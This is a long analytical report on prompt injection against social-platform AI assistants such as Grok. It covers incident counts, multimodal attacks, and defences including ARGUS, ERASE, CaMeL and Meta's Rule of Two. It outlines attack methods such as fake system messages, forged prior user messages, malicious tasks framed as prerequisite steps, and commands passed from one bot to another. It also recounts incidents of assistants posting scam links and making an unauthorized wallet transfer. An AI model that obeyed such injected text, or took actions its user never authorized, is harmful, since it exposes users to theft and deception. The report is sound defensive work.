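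A few accounts can also produce most of the injections in a count. On 31 January, in a campaign identified by 10a Labs, two accounts that probably belonged to one person posted an injection 1,884 times, including 1,018 times in one minute. The text imitated a hidden system message to get agents to upvote and follow. The campaign is more than three times as large as the total number of prompt injections that Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted over a period that includes that day. The researchers may have classified the copies as API injection, or their archive may have missed many of them.

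Programming mistakes can have an equally large effect. *The Substring Trap* describes a keyword scan that initially flagged prompt injection in 9.87% of 207,391 posts from networks for AI agents. After the researcher corrected three lines of the matching code, the figure fell to 1.48%.

Even a reliable rate for Moltbook would be weak evidence of the rate on X or Facebook. Nearly every reader on Moltbook is supposed to be an AI agent, so an attacker there has much more reason to write for models.

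### What these searches miss

The most obvious gap is social networks. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, and Google notes that this excludes most content on LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google left social media for a separate study.

The searches also covered only text. They would miss an instruction in a photo, a video frame or a voice track, so they don't measure how often people use the image and audio attacks that researchers have tested in laboratories. A website can also hide its injection from the archive's crawler by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents.

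Keyword searches mainly find wording that researchers already know. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. Their search could easily have missed an attacker who wrote in another language, used a code or made a polite request. The researchers therefore describe their total as a lower bound.

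They would also miss an attack that contains no instruction. A search of this kind would probably have missed both of the known crimes that used Grok's public replies, because the video ads contained no instruction and the Bankr attacker wrote his in Morse code.

The evidence shows that attacks happen on the large social platforms but gives no usable rate, and the web figures can't supply one. @grok received roughly 7.1 million calls in the last week of August 2025. If each call had led the assistant to one random page from Common Crawl, it would have encountered about 57 injections, or fewer than one if we count only pages where the injection was in a user's comment. Grok reads posts rather than random web pages, and there is no good reason to prefer either number.

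X and Meta could measure how common these injections are by having people check a random sample of everything their assistants receive, including images and sound, for both instructions and planted falsehoods. Neither company appears to have published such a count.

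## Can a model learn to ignore instructions found in media?

A model can learn to ignore many of the instructions it finds in pictures, video and sound. Two recent defences cut the attack success rate to almost zero in laboratory tests. But those tests used fixed attacks, and most defences do much worse against attackers who keep changing their attack until it works.

### Four common defences

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instructions. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, and text in a post or web page shouldn't count as an instruction. In a typical training example, the outside content contains an injected instruction, and the model gets a reward for doing what the user asked instead.

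Training a model to ignore instructions found in media can protect against instructions in any type of media, as long as the training examples include that type. When Lu and colleagues trained multimodal models this way, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 2.3% for images, from 28.2% to 1.6% for video and from 12.6% to 1.4% for sound. The training also made the model worse at its normal work, reducing its share of correct answers about harmless images from 49.6% to 40.7%.

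An easier defence is to mark outside content as data. One version, Spotlighting, adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model on task. Both mainly protect against typed instructions. Software could also put markers around a picture, but it can't easily mark an instruction inside the picture separately from the rest.

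Warning a model about prompt injection can backfire. When Lu and colleagues added such a warning to the developer's instructions, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 10.7% for images but rose from 12.6% to 27.9% for sound. They suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the injected instruction.

A detector is a separate program that checks outside content and blocks it if it seems to contain an attack. Most detectors read only text. To check a photo or a voice track, a platform needs a detector trained on images or sound, or software that first converts the photo or audio to text. Even then, a detector that looks for instructions would miss an attack that contains none, like the planted comments in the OpenClaw study.

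False alarms are also a problem on a large platform. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 7.1 million weekly calls to @grok, or about 7,100, involved an injection. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls would stop about 6,400 attacks but also block about 71,000 harmless calls, so about eleven of every twelve blocked calls would be harmless.

DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, is a small language model that receives the user's request and the outside text, removes any injected instructions from the text, and passes on the rest. It can't delete every command, because some are content the user needs, such as the items in a to-do list. Social media posts also contain many harmless commands, such as "tag a friend". In its developers' tests, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, and the protected models did their normal tasks only about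 1% worse.

DataFilter handles only text, but Lu and colleagues tested the same idea on images and video, using AI editing software to erase the injected text. The attack success rate fell to zero for images and 1.5% for video, but editing took about 13 seconds per image and almost ten minutes per video. That is probably too slow for an assistant that answers in a public thread.

### ARGUS: steering the model back to the user

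ARGUS, which Lu and colleagues published in December 2025, works inside the model instead of on its input. As a model processes a request, each layer produces numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows whether the model is following the user or the attacker.

The researchers built test sets for images, video and sound by inserting instructions into existing collections of media and questions. For images, they put the instruction in black text on a white block beside the picture. For video, they showed the same kind of block in a three-second clip at the start, middle or end. For sound, they inserted synthetic speech at one of those points. Every attack in the final test was an instruction to ignore other instructions and print some random strings. The attacks used for training had different wording and different tasks.

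To find the pattern, the researchers recorded the model's activations for two versions of each training example, one ending with the answer the user wanted and the other with the answer the attacker wanted. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means the model is following the attacker, and a negative score means it is following the user. In most layers, the probes were almost 100% accurate.

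The weights also show how to change the model's behavior. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction lowers the score and pushes the model back toward the user's request. For every token after the first, ARGUS calculates the smallest shift that brings the score down to a safe level:

**Reduction in score = max(0, s + τ)**

Here s is the current score and τ is a safety margin, so the score should end up at −τ or lower. If s is 3 and τ is 2, ARGUS lowers the score by 5, to −2. If the score is already −4, ARGUS changes nothing. ARGUS always gives the first token a fixed push.

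Steering the models too strongly made them worse at answering the user. The researchers found several directions that separated the two behaviors and used the combination that preserved the most correct answers.

ARGUS also has a detector in the early layers that turns on the steering only if the input seems to contain an injection. A final check in the late layers replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

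| | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defence | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Attack success with ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers under attack, without a defence | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| Correct answers under attack, with ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with no attack, with or without ARGUS | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| Time added by ARGUS | 3 ms | 6 ms | 4 ms |

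These are excellent results, but they come from two small models, Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for sound. Only someone who runs the model can change its activations. xAI and Meta could do this with their own assistants, but a developer who rents another company's model usually couldn't.

The unchanged scores on harmless media also may not hold for unfamiliar requests, because the ordinary questions in the test resembled those in ARGUS's training data.

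### Learning from a blanked-out copy

Hong, Ma and colleagues retested ARGUS on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, in *Erase the Injected Region* (October 2026). ARGUS still blocked nearly all attacks but also blocked many harmless answers. On a set of school-level math problems, the version trained on images refused 82.9% of the time and the version trained on sound 96.0%.

ARGUS's final check caused these refusals, so a platform could avoid them by turning the check off. But in the original tests, doing so raised attack success on images from 0.1% to 4.3%. Hong and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used some approximations to score ARGUS, so the exact refusal rates need confirmation.

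Their own method, ERASE, trains a model to answer as if someone had erased the injection. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher never changes, and it receives the file with the injected part blanked out, using white for images, silence for sound and black frames for video. The student receives the attacked file and writes an answer. At each step, the training software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token:

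**KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))**

P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and Q(v) is the student's. The result is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities. Suppose the user asks which animal is in a recording. The teacher gives "dog" a probability of 90%, but the student, influenced by an injected voice, gives it only 20%. If all other tokens are grouped together, the difference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. Training changes the student to reduce this number. After training, the student runs without the teacher, and nobody has to find or erase the injection.

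The blank part gives both copies a file with the same length and layout. When the teacher received the original clean recordings instead, the trained model's average word error rate in transcribing speech was 22.1%, compared with 8.8% with the blank part.

The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered the user's question correctly. SecOPD is a similar method designed for attacks in text.

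| Condition | Sound | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 60.6% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Attack, no defence | 25.9% | 42.6% | 20.2% |
| Attack, ARGUS | 33.1% | 49.8% | 36.8% |
| Attack, SecOPD | 58.5% | 51.7% | 36.6% |
| Attack, ERASE | 60.1% | 54.1% | 39.4% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases for sound, 4.6% for images and 26.9% for video. ERASE and SecOPD both reduced all three rates to zero. ERASE also did so on the larger 7B version of the model, although SecOPD gave slightly more correct answers for sound on that version. More than one method of training on media therefore seems to work.

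The researchers also measured how much the model's probabilities changed when they blanked out the injection. For injections in sound, the average difference was 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS stopped the model from obeying the injected voice, but the voice still affected what the model wrote. This helps explain why the model's answers about sound were so often wrong with ARGUS.

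Hong and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to ERASE, and they list this as a limitation. Their method also assumes that the injection has its own part of the image or recording. An instruction in faint letters across a photo, or in a voice mixed under music, overlaps with content the user may need, so blanking out the instruction could remove that content too. The benchmark used for both ARGUS and ERASE contained only separate, easily noticed injections, so the results give little evidence about hidden text or adversarial perturbations.

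### What happens when the attacker adapts?

Testing a defence against fixed attacks shows whether it stops those attacks, but a real attacker can notice that one failed and try another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence should survive this kind of adaptive attack before anyone calls it robust.

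The researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Their software generated attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the responses and used the scores to write better attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, not how little computing power it would take.

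Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A standard set of attacks on AI agents succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Prompt sandwiching doesn't help much against this attack, because repeating the user's request gives the model another reason to complete the supposed first step.

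*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on the same tasks, such as answering questions about documents and summarizing news. The injections were designed to make the model add phishing links or ads to its answer, or falsely report a technical fault or a blocked account. In the adaptive attack, a small language model rewrote each injection in up to ten styles, then revised it based on how the defended system responded. The table shows average results for five of the defences.

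| Defence | Type | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Score on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | Filter | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| SecAlign++ | Training | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but it flagged so much harmless text that the system became nearly useless. Among the defences that still let the model do most of its work, SecAlign++ resisted the adaptive attack best, but it considerably lowered the model's score on normal tasks.

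DataFilter did worse than in its developers' tests, even against the fixed attack. On SEP and AgentDojo, two of the test collections its developers used, Geng and colleagues measured attack success rates of only 1% and 8%. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the new tasks, which suggests a platform should test a defence on its own posts before relying on it.

Large commercial models also carried out injected tasks. When Geng and colleagues inserted the malicious task without any special wording, it succeeded in 31% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% on GPT-5 and 83% on Gemini 3 Pro. The rate was 76% on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had specifically trained to rank sources of instructions. All four models are now old.

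The PIArena tests and the tests of Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching used only text. Nobody appears to have published a comparable adaptive test of ARGUS or ERASE. Chen, Tsai and colleagues put tuned lines of text in images, and these worked much better than plain written instructions, so adaptation seems to matter for images too.

Public replies make it easy for an attacker to refine an injection on a social network. He can post several versions, tag the assistant under each one and see which works. Private answers hide the results from other people, but the attacker can still run the same tests from his own account.

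### How often do attacks work on recent models?

Companies now publish injection rates for many of their models, but the tests differ so much that a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. The table also includes the most relevant image tests from outside researchers.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Images or video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Outside test of AI agents, one attempt | 0.1% | Unclear |
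| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tuned line of text, by Chen, Tsai and colleagues | 47% | Images |
| GPT-5.5 | Same | 47% | Images |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 85% | Images |
| Grok 4.3 | Fixed instructions in documents, by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues | 64.3% | Images |

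The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. The security company Gray Swan ran the test with the UK AI Security Institute, using 19 scenarios. Mythos Preview was a very large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, which had a rate of about 18%, and Sonnet 4.6, which had a rate of about 14%.

The evidence on Anthropic's next models is mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), which summarizes the company's documentation, gives a rate of 0.41% for coding attacks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both could be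 right if the model improved on some tests and got worse on others.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections, which matter more for an assistant that reads posts, succeeded about 75 times as often.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. The rates in the table may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or the current Grok. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision, which might also make faint text easier to read.

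The image tests have by far the highest rates, but this doesn't show that pictures are more dangerous than text. Grok 4.3 followed the same instructions even more often when they were typed, and the outside researchers used different tasks and attacks than the companies did. A platform still can't assume that a rate measured on emails and code applies to memes or videos.

### What does a 1% success rate mean?

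If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Even a very low success rate gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63.4% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. Chen, Tsai and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 attempts per picture and reached a 47% success rate on two models. Independent attempts with a success rate of 0.04% each would give the same result, although their attacker also learned from its failures.

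Real attempts are not fully independent, since repeating an attack that a model reliably ignores doesn't help much. If each attempt on Mythos Preview had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time, but the notes on Anthropic's documentation describe the rate after 100 attempts as still near zero. The 100-attempt rate is better evidence of robustness than the single-attempt rate.

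It also matters whether a percentage counts attempts or scenarios. The coding test of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the models are far more secure.

A platform's total traffic also matters. If about 7,100 calls a week involved an injection, a 1% success rate would produce about 71 hijacked answers a week, and a 0.1% rate would produce about seven. But an attacker who found a post that worked every time could reuse it until the platform noticed, and the average rate would then be a poor measure of the harm.

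### Is a complete fix possible?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better separation of instructions and data can't solve the whole problem. An agent sometimes needs to act on outside content. For example, someone might email a request for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but doing so completes the attack if the approval is false.

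The proof considers two situations, one genuine and one fraudulent, that give the agent identical information. The agent must therefore act with the same probability in both. If it approves refunds in these situations 80% of the time, it will pay 80% of the fraudulent ones and refuse 20% of the genuine ones. Making it stricter reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. To reduce both, the agent needs more evidence, such as confirmation from the department head.

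The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how often such pairs occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish this frequency, which depends on what an agent can verify. They expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as agents work more independently.

Experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much false context can matter. Researchers gave the model control of an email account, but the user had not authorized it to send anything. Ordinary emails claiming permission got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had the same model write and revise up to 45 attack emails for each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of them. Its most common method was to include a forged earlier message from the user. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

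This attack should be easier to stop on a social network. An email can quote a message that the user never wrote, and the agent in the experiment had no way to check. X and Meta know which account wrote each post, so their software could flag a supposed message from the user that came from another account. An assistant that only explains posts also rarely needs permission from them, so it could ignore any claim of permission in a post with little harm to its normal work.

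False facts are harder to defend against than injected instructions. If someone asks where a video comes from and the only source is a false caption, the model can't find the true answer by ranking or removing instructions. Geng and colleagues found that planting false information in documents succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence and in 58% with SecAlign++. The impossibility argument is therefore more convincing for false information than for a stranger's commands.

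Training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. When emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission, the trained version sent unauthorized replies in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. It also flagged fewer suspicious emails (54.6% versus 89.8%). Learning to avoid familiar attack phrases evidently didn't make it better at judging what the user had allowed.

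A simple instruction from the user can prevent some of these mistakes. In another test, a colleague's email combined an authorized task with a request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrongly contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that external messages needed approval, both stopped, and GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 65% to 12%.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also believes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Models still receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, which supports this view. Nobody has shown that training can make a model reliably ignore every possible instruction in that sequence while still using the information around it.

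But the risk can be manageable without disappearing, just as most people can still use email even though providers haven't eliminated spam. If the fall from about 18% to 0.1% on Gray Swan's test carried over to social networks, attackers would need many more attempts, giving the platform more chances to notice them and block their accounts.

The evidence that models can learn to ignore instructions found in media is still thin, especially for images, video and sound. Tests can also miss the attacks that matter most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests. An attack success rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for an assistant that can only write replies, but not for one that can spend money from a wallet.

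## What can a platform do if the model can still be fooled?

A platform can limit the damage when an attack on the model succeeds. Ordinary software controls what goes into the prompt, which links and pictures come out, and what the assistant can do. It can enforce rules at each of these points, whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system limits how much the worker can pay out.

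OpenAI recommends this approach partly because detectors, which classify inputs as malicious or harmless, miss the best attacks. It describes an email from 2025 that looked like an ordinary note about a company restructuring and got ChatGPT to follow its instructions in 50% of tests. OpenAI says detectors usually miss such emails because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie.

### From upload to reply

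When someone uploads a post, the platform can scan every field for links, including card fields, alt text and link previews. ThaiCERT recommended this after the 2025 video-ad campaign, along with a filter on links in Grok's answers. The scanner should look for any text that would work as a web address, since Grok can turn plain text into a clickable link. The platform should also rescan ads while they run, because the site behind a link can change after the upload.

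Software can remove file metadata by copying only the pixels into a new file. It has to do this to the copy the assistant receives, not just the one users can download. Software can also delete invisible tag characters, which Rehberger called a simple change. Neither measure affects instructions that people can see.

Next, software assembles the prompt, and it can leave out any field that the question doesn't require. Grok needs the "From:" line to say where a video came from, but not to translate the caption. The same applies to data about the user. Rehberger's PDF could give false facts to chosen readers only because xAI had put each user's name, handle and region in the prompt.

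If software shrinks a picture, the platform's scanner should check the shrunken version. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product must shrink them, the firm recommends showing users a preview of the exact image the model receives. A preview would help less on a social network than in a private chat, because the person asking about a picture often didn't upload it and may not look at the preview.

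The assistant's answer should then get a link check at least as strict as an ad's. X could also apply Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy by letting Grok name a site that appears in an ad but not post a clickable link to it. This rule works even for a domain nobody has seen before, because it depends on where the address came from.

The app that displays the answer should not load pictures from unknown servers. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a version of this rule that doesn't need a list of trusted sites. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has recorded exactly that address. If an attacker gets the model to add a user's email address to the end of a link, the altered link probably won't match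 any recorded address. The software then directs the agent to try another site or warns the user.

This check prevents only leaks through the address itself. A phishing page that the crawler had already found would pass.

Software can ask the user to confirm an action before the assistant carries it out. Trail of Bits recommends this for any sensitive tool call, especially one prompted by text in an image. The request should show details such as the recipient and the exact data, so that the user can notice if something is wrong.

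### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designs limit harm without checking each post or link. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker usually needs all three to steal data or misuse an account. If a task requires all three, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. For example, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details would have to ask before making a booking.

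The rule can be applied to the assistants and agents in the documented cases.

| System | Untrustworthy input? | Private data or sensitive systems? | Can act or communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| @grok in public threads | Yes | Presumably not | Yes |
| Grok in X's iPhone app, 2024 | Yes | Yes, the chat history | Yes, by having the app load pictures |
| Comet, 2025 | Yes | Yes, the user's accounts | Yes |
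| Bankrbot, 2026 | Yes | Yes, the wallets | Yes |
| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Yes | Yes, account settings | Yes |

All four systems with three properties had serious failures. Meta announced its support assistant about five months after publishing the rule. A second check before each email address change would have protected against even the bug that Meta blamed for the Instagram takeovers.

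The @grok account seems to have only two of the properties, but Bankr had given it a wallet that nobody at xAI administered. A platform can therefore misjudge an assistant's properties if it looks only at its own software.

The rule also allows some harm. The fraudsters in 2025 needed no private data, so Grok could post their links without breaking the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer.

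Removing each property makes the assistant less useful in a different way. If it can't read strangers' posts, a social-platform assistant loses most of its purpose. Without private data, it can't personalize its answers. If it has to ask before acting, it is slower and needs a person's attention.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The tradeoff, according to the paper, is that such an agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

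Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, applies this idea by having one model plan the task before another reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. It never sees the untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
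3. When the task involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m. The planning model writes a program that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. If a stranger has posted an instruction to forward the whole channel to someone else, the agent doesn't follow it, because the program has no forwarding step.

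The stranger could instead post a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL's labels are meant to prevent this by recording that the address came from the channel, so that a policy can block messages to any recipient taken from untrusted text. But the policy would also block the message if the address was genuine, and the user would have to supply the address.

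Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent gives tasks to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, also controls what the agents pass to each other.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
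| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. The strongest models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, but the attacks were fixed rather than adaptive. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), one detector blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Defences that restrict what an agent can do generally held up better. CaMeL should have this advantage too, because it doesn't have to recognize an attack.

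On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in that program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected.

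Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results measure the effect of fixing the plan in advance but not the effect of checking the labels. They also note that the interpreter can wrongly label a value as trusted when untrusted data influenced it indirectly.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that work by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for agents that use text-based tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

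Agents that plan their steps in advance can still go wrong. In one attack, an ad imitated a cookie pop-up. The plan already included closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicked the ad and went to the attacker's site. The attacker had misled the model reading the screen without adding a step to the plan.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a design that shows the planning model only the parts of the screen that fixed rules identify as trusted. Strangers write most of what appears on a social feed, so the model might see little beyond the platform's own buttons.

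For an assistant that only explains posts, CaMeL would add little protection, though it would also have few drawbacks. The program would read the thread, have the quarantined model summarize it and show the result, so a false statement in the thread could still end up in the summary. CaMeL's labels could be more useful, because they would let the platform enforce its link rule on any address that came from an ad.

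### One bot's reply is not another bot's order

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if one agent's output becomes another's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a database agent, a coordinator and an agent that sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as the user's order and sent the email.

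Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarize the rule as "crossing an agent boundary must not implicitly upgrade the trust of information."

Bankrbot broke this rule when it treated Grok's translation of a stranger's post as an order. A public post has no separate channel for data, so the simplest solution is for bots to ignore orders in other bots' posts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't show which actions its holder has authorized. Grok's account was a valid credential for the wallet, but nobody at xAI had authorized a transfer.

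Bankr once blocked replies from Grok but lost the block in a rewrite, so developers should also have an automated test that fails if such a block disappears. CryptoSlate suggests that platforms check an assistant's replies for text that looks like a command to another bot before posting them.

This rule takes away less functionality than CaMeL does. People could no longer have one bot send commands to another in a public thread, but they could still send the commands themselves.

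### Which attacks would these controls have stopped?

The answers in this table benefit from hindsight, since an attacker who met one of these controls might have tried something else.

| Attack | Control that would probably have stopped it | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Links from video ads, 2025 | A ban on clickable links from ads in Grok's replies, or a scan of the "From:" field if it recognized the site | Post the link from his own account |
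| Chat leak in X's iPhone app, 2024 | No pictures from unknown servers | Have Grok show a link that leaks data if the user clicks it |
| Invisible characters, 2024 | Removal of tag characters | Write the instruction visibly |
| False facts for chosen readers, 2024 | No names or regions in the prompt | Give every reader the same false facts |
| Trigger word in Grok 3, 2025 | None of them | Change Grok's answers |
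| Calendar data sent by a shrunken picture, 2025 | Confirmation before sending | Change the answer |
| Comet takeover, 2025 | Confirmation before logging in or posting | Falsify the summary |
| Bankr transfer, 2026 | No orders from other bots' replies, or a spending limit | Have Grok post misleading text |
| Instagram takeovers, 2026 | A check that the email address belongs to the account | Break into the owner's email first |
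| Adversa AI's data leak, 2026 | No automatic requests to unknown addresses | Falsify the summary |
| Opinions planted in an agent's memory (laboratory) | No untrusted text in lasting memory | Bias answers while the agent is reading the comments |

The controls work best against leaked data and unauthorized actions, because software can detect a request to a server or a transfer of money. They are much less effective against false answers. Fabian Stelzer's trigger word only got Grok to write a haiku, so there was no link, leak or action to block. Searching only trusted accounts would have excluded his post, but then Grok could hardly answer questions about what people on X are saying.

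### Do the controls work in practice?

Link checks can miss new domains and redirects. OpenAI gives redirects as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, since a link to a well-known site can forward the visitor elsewhere. Smartlinks like those in the 2025 campaign can also send the platform's scanner to one site and a user to another.

A platform can follow a link's redirects and check the link again when someone clicks. X is well placed to do this because links in posts go through its own link shortener, so it can disable a link after Grok has posted it. If a scan at upload caught 80% of malicious links and a scan at the click caught half of the rest, 10% would still get through. A ban on clickable links from ads would cover that 10% too, because it doesn't depend on recognizing bad sites.

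Removing fields can also make answers worse. Without alt text or a transcript, an assistant may misunderstand a video, and a photo's time and location can help show whether it is genuine. But software can often keep the useful part of a field and remove the rest. It can require a date to be in a date format and a location to be two numbers. An attacker could still enter a false date, but couldn't write a sentence there. Alt text and transcripts have to remain free text, so a platform has to choose between better answers and less exposure to prompt injection.

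People may approve confirmations by habit. OpenAI says frequent warnings train people to click through them, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its own rule can fail. Neither gives measurements, but the concern is plausible. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and is fooled by one attack a year, its user will see about 7,300 requests for each one caused by an attack.

Platforms can ask users to confirm only the actions that are hard to undo. They can also set limits that work even when nobody is paying attention. CryptoSlate recommends lists of approved recipients and spending limits, enforced by code outside the model. With a limit of $100 a day, the Bankr attacker would have got $100 that day instead of tokens worth at least $150,000. Bankr also lets account owners turn off commands from replies on X.

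### What can users do?

WeLiveSecurity advises people not to trust a chatbot's answers blindly and to hover over a link to see where it leads. On a phone, pressing and holding the link often does the same. This can expose a disguised address, but if the link redirects, only the first address is visible. It is safer not to follow any link in a public reply to an ad, even if the platform's own assistant posted the reply.

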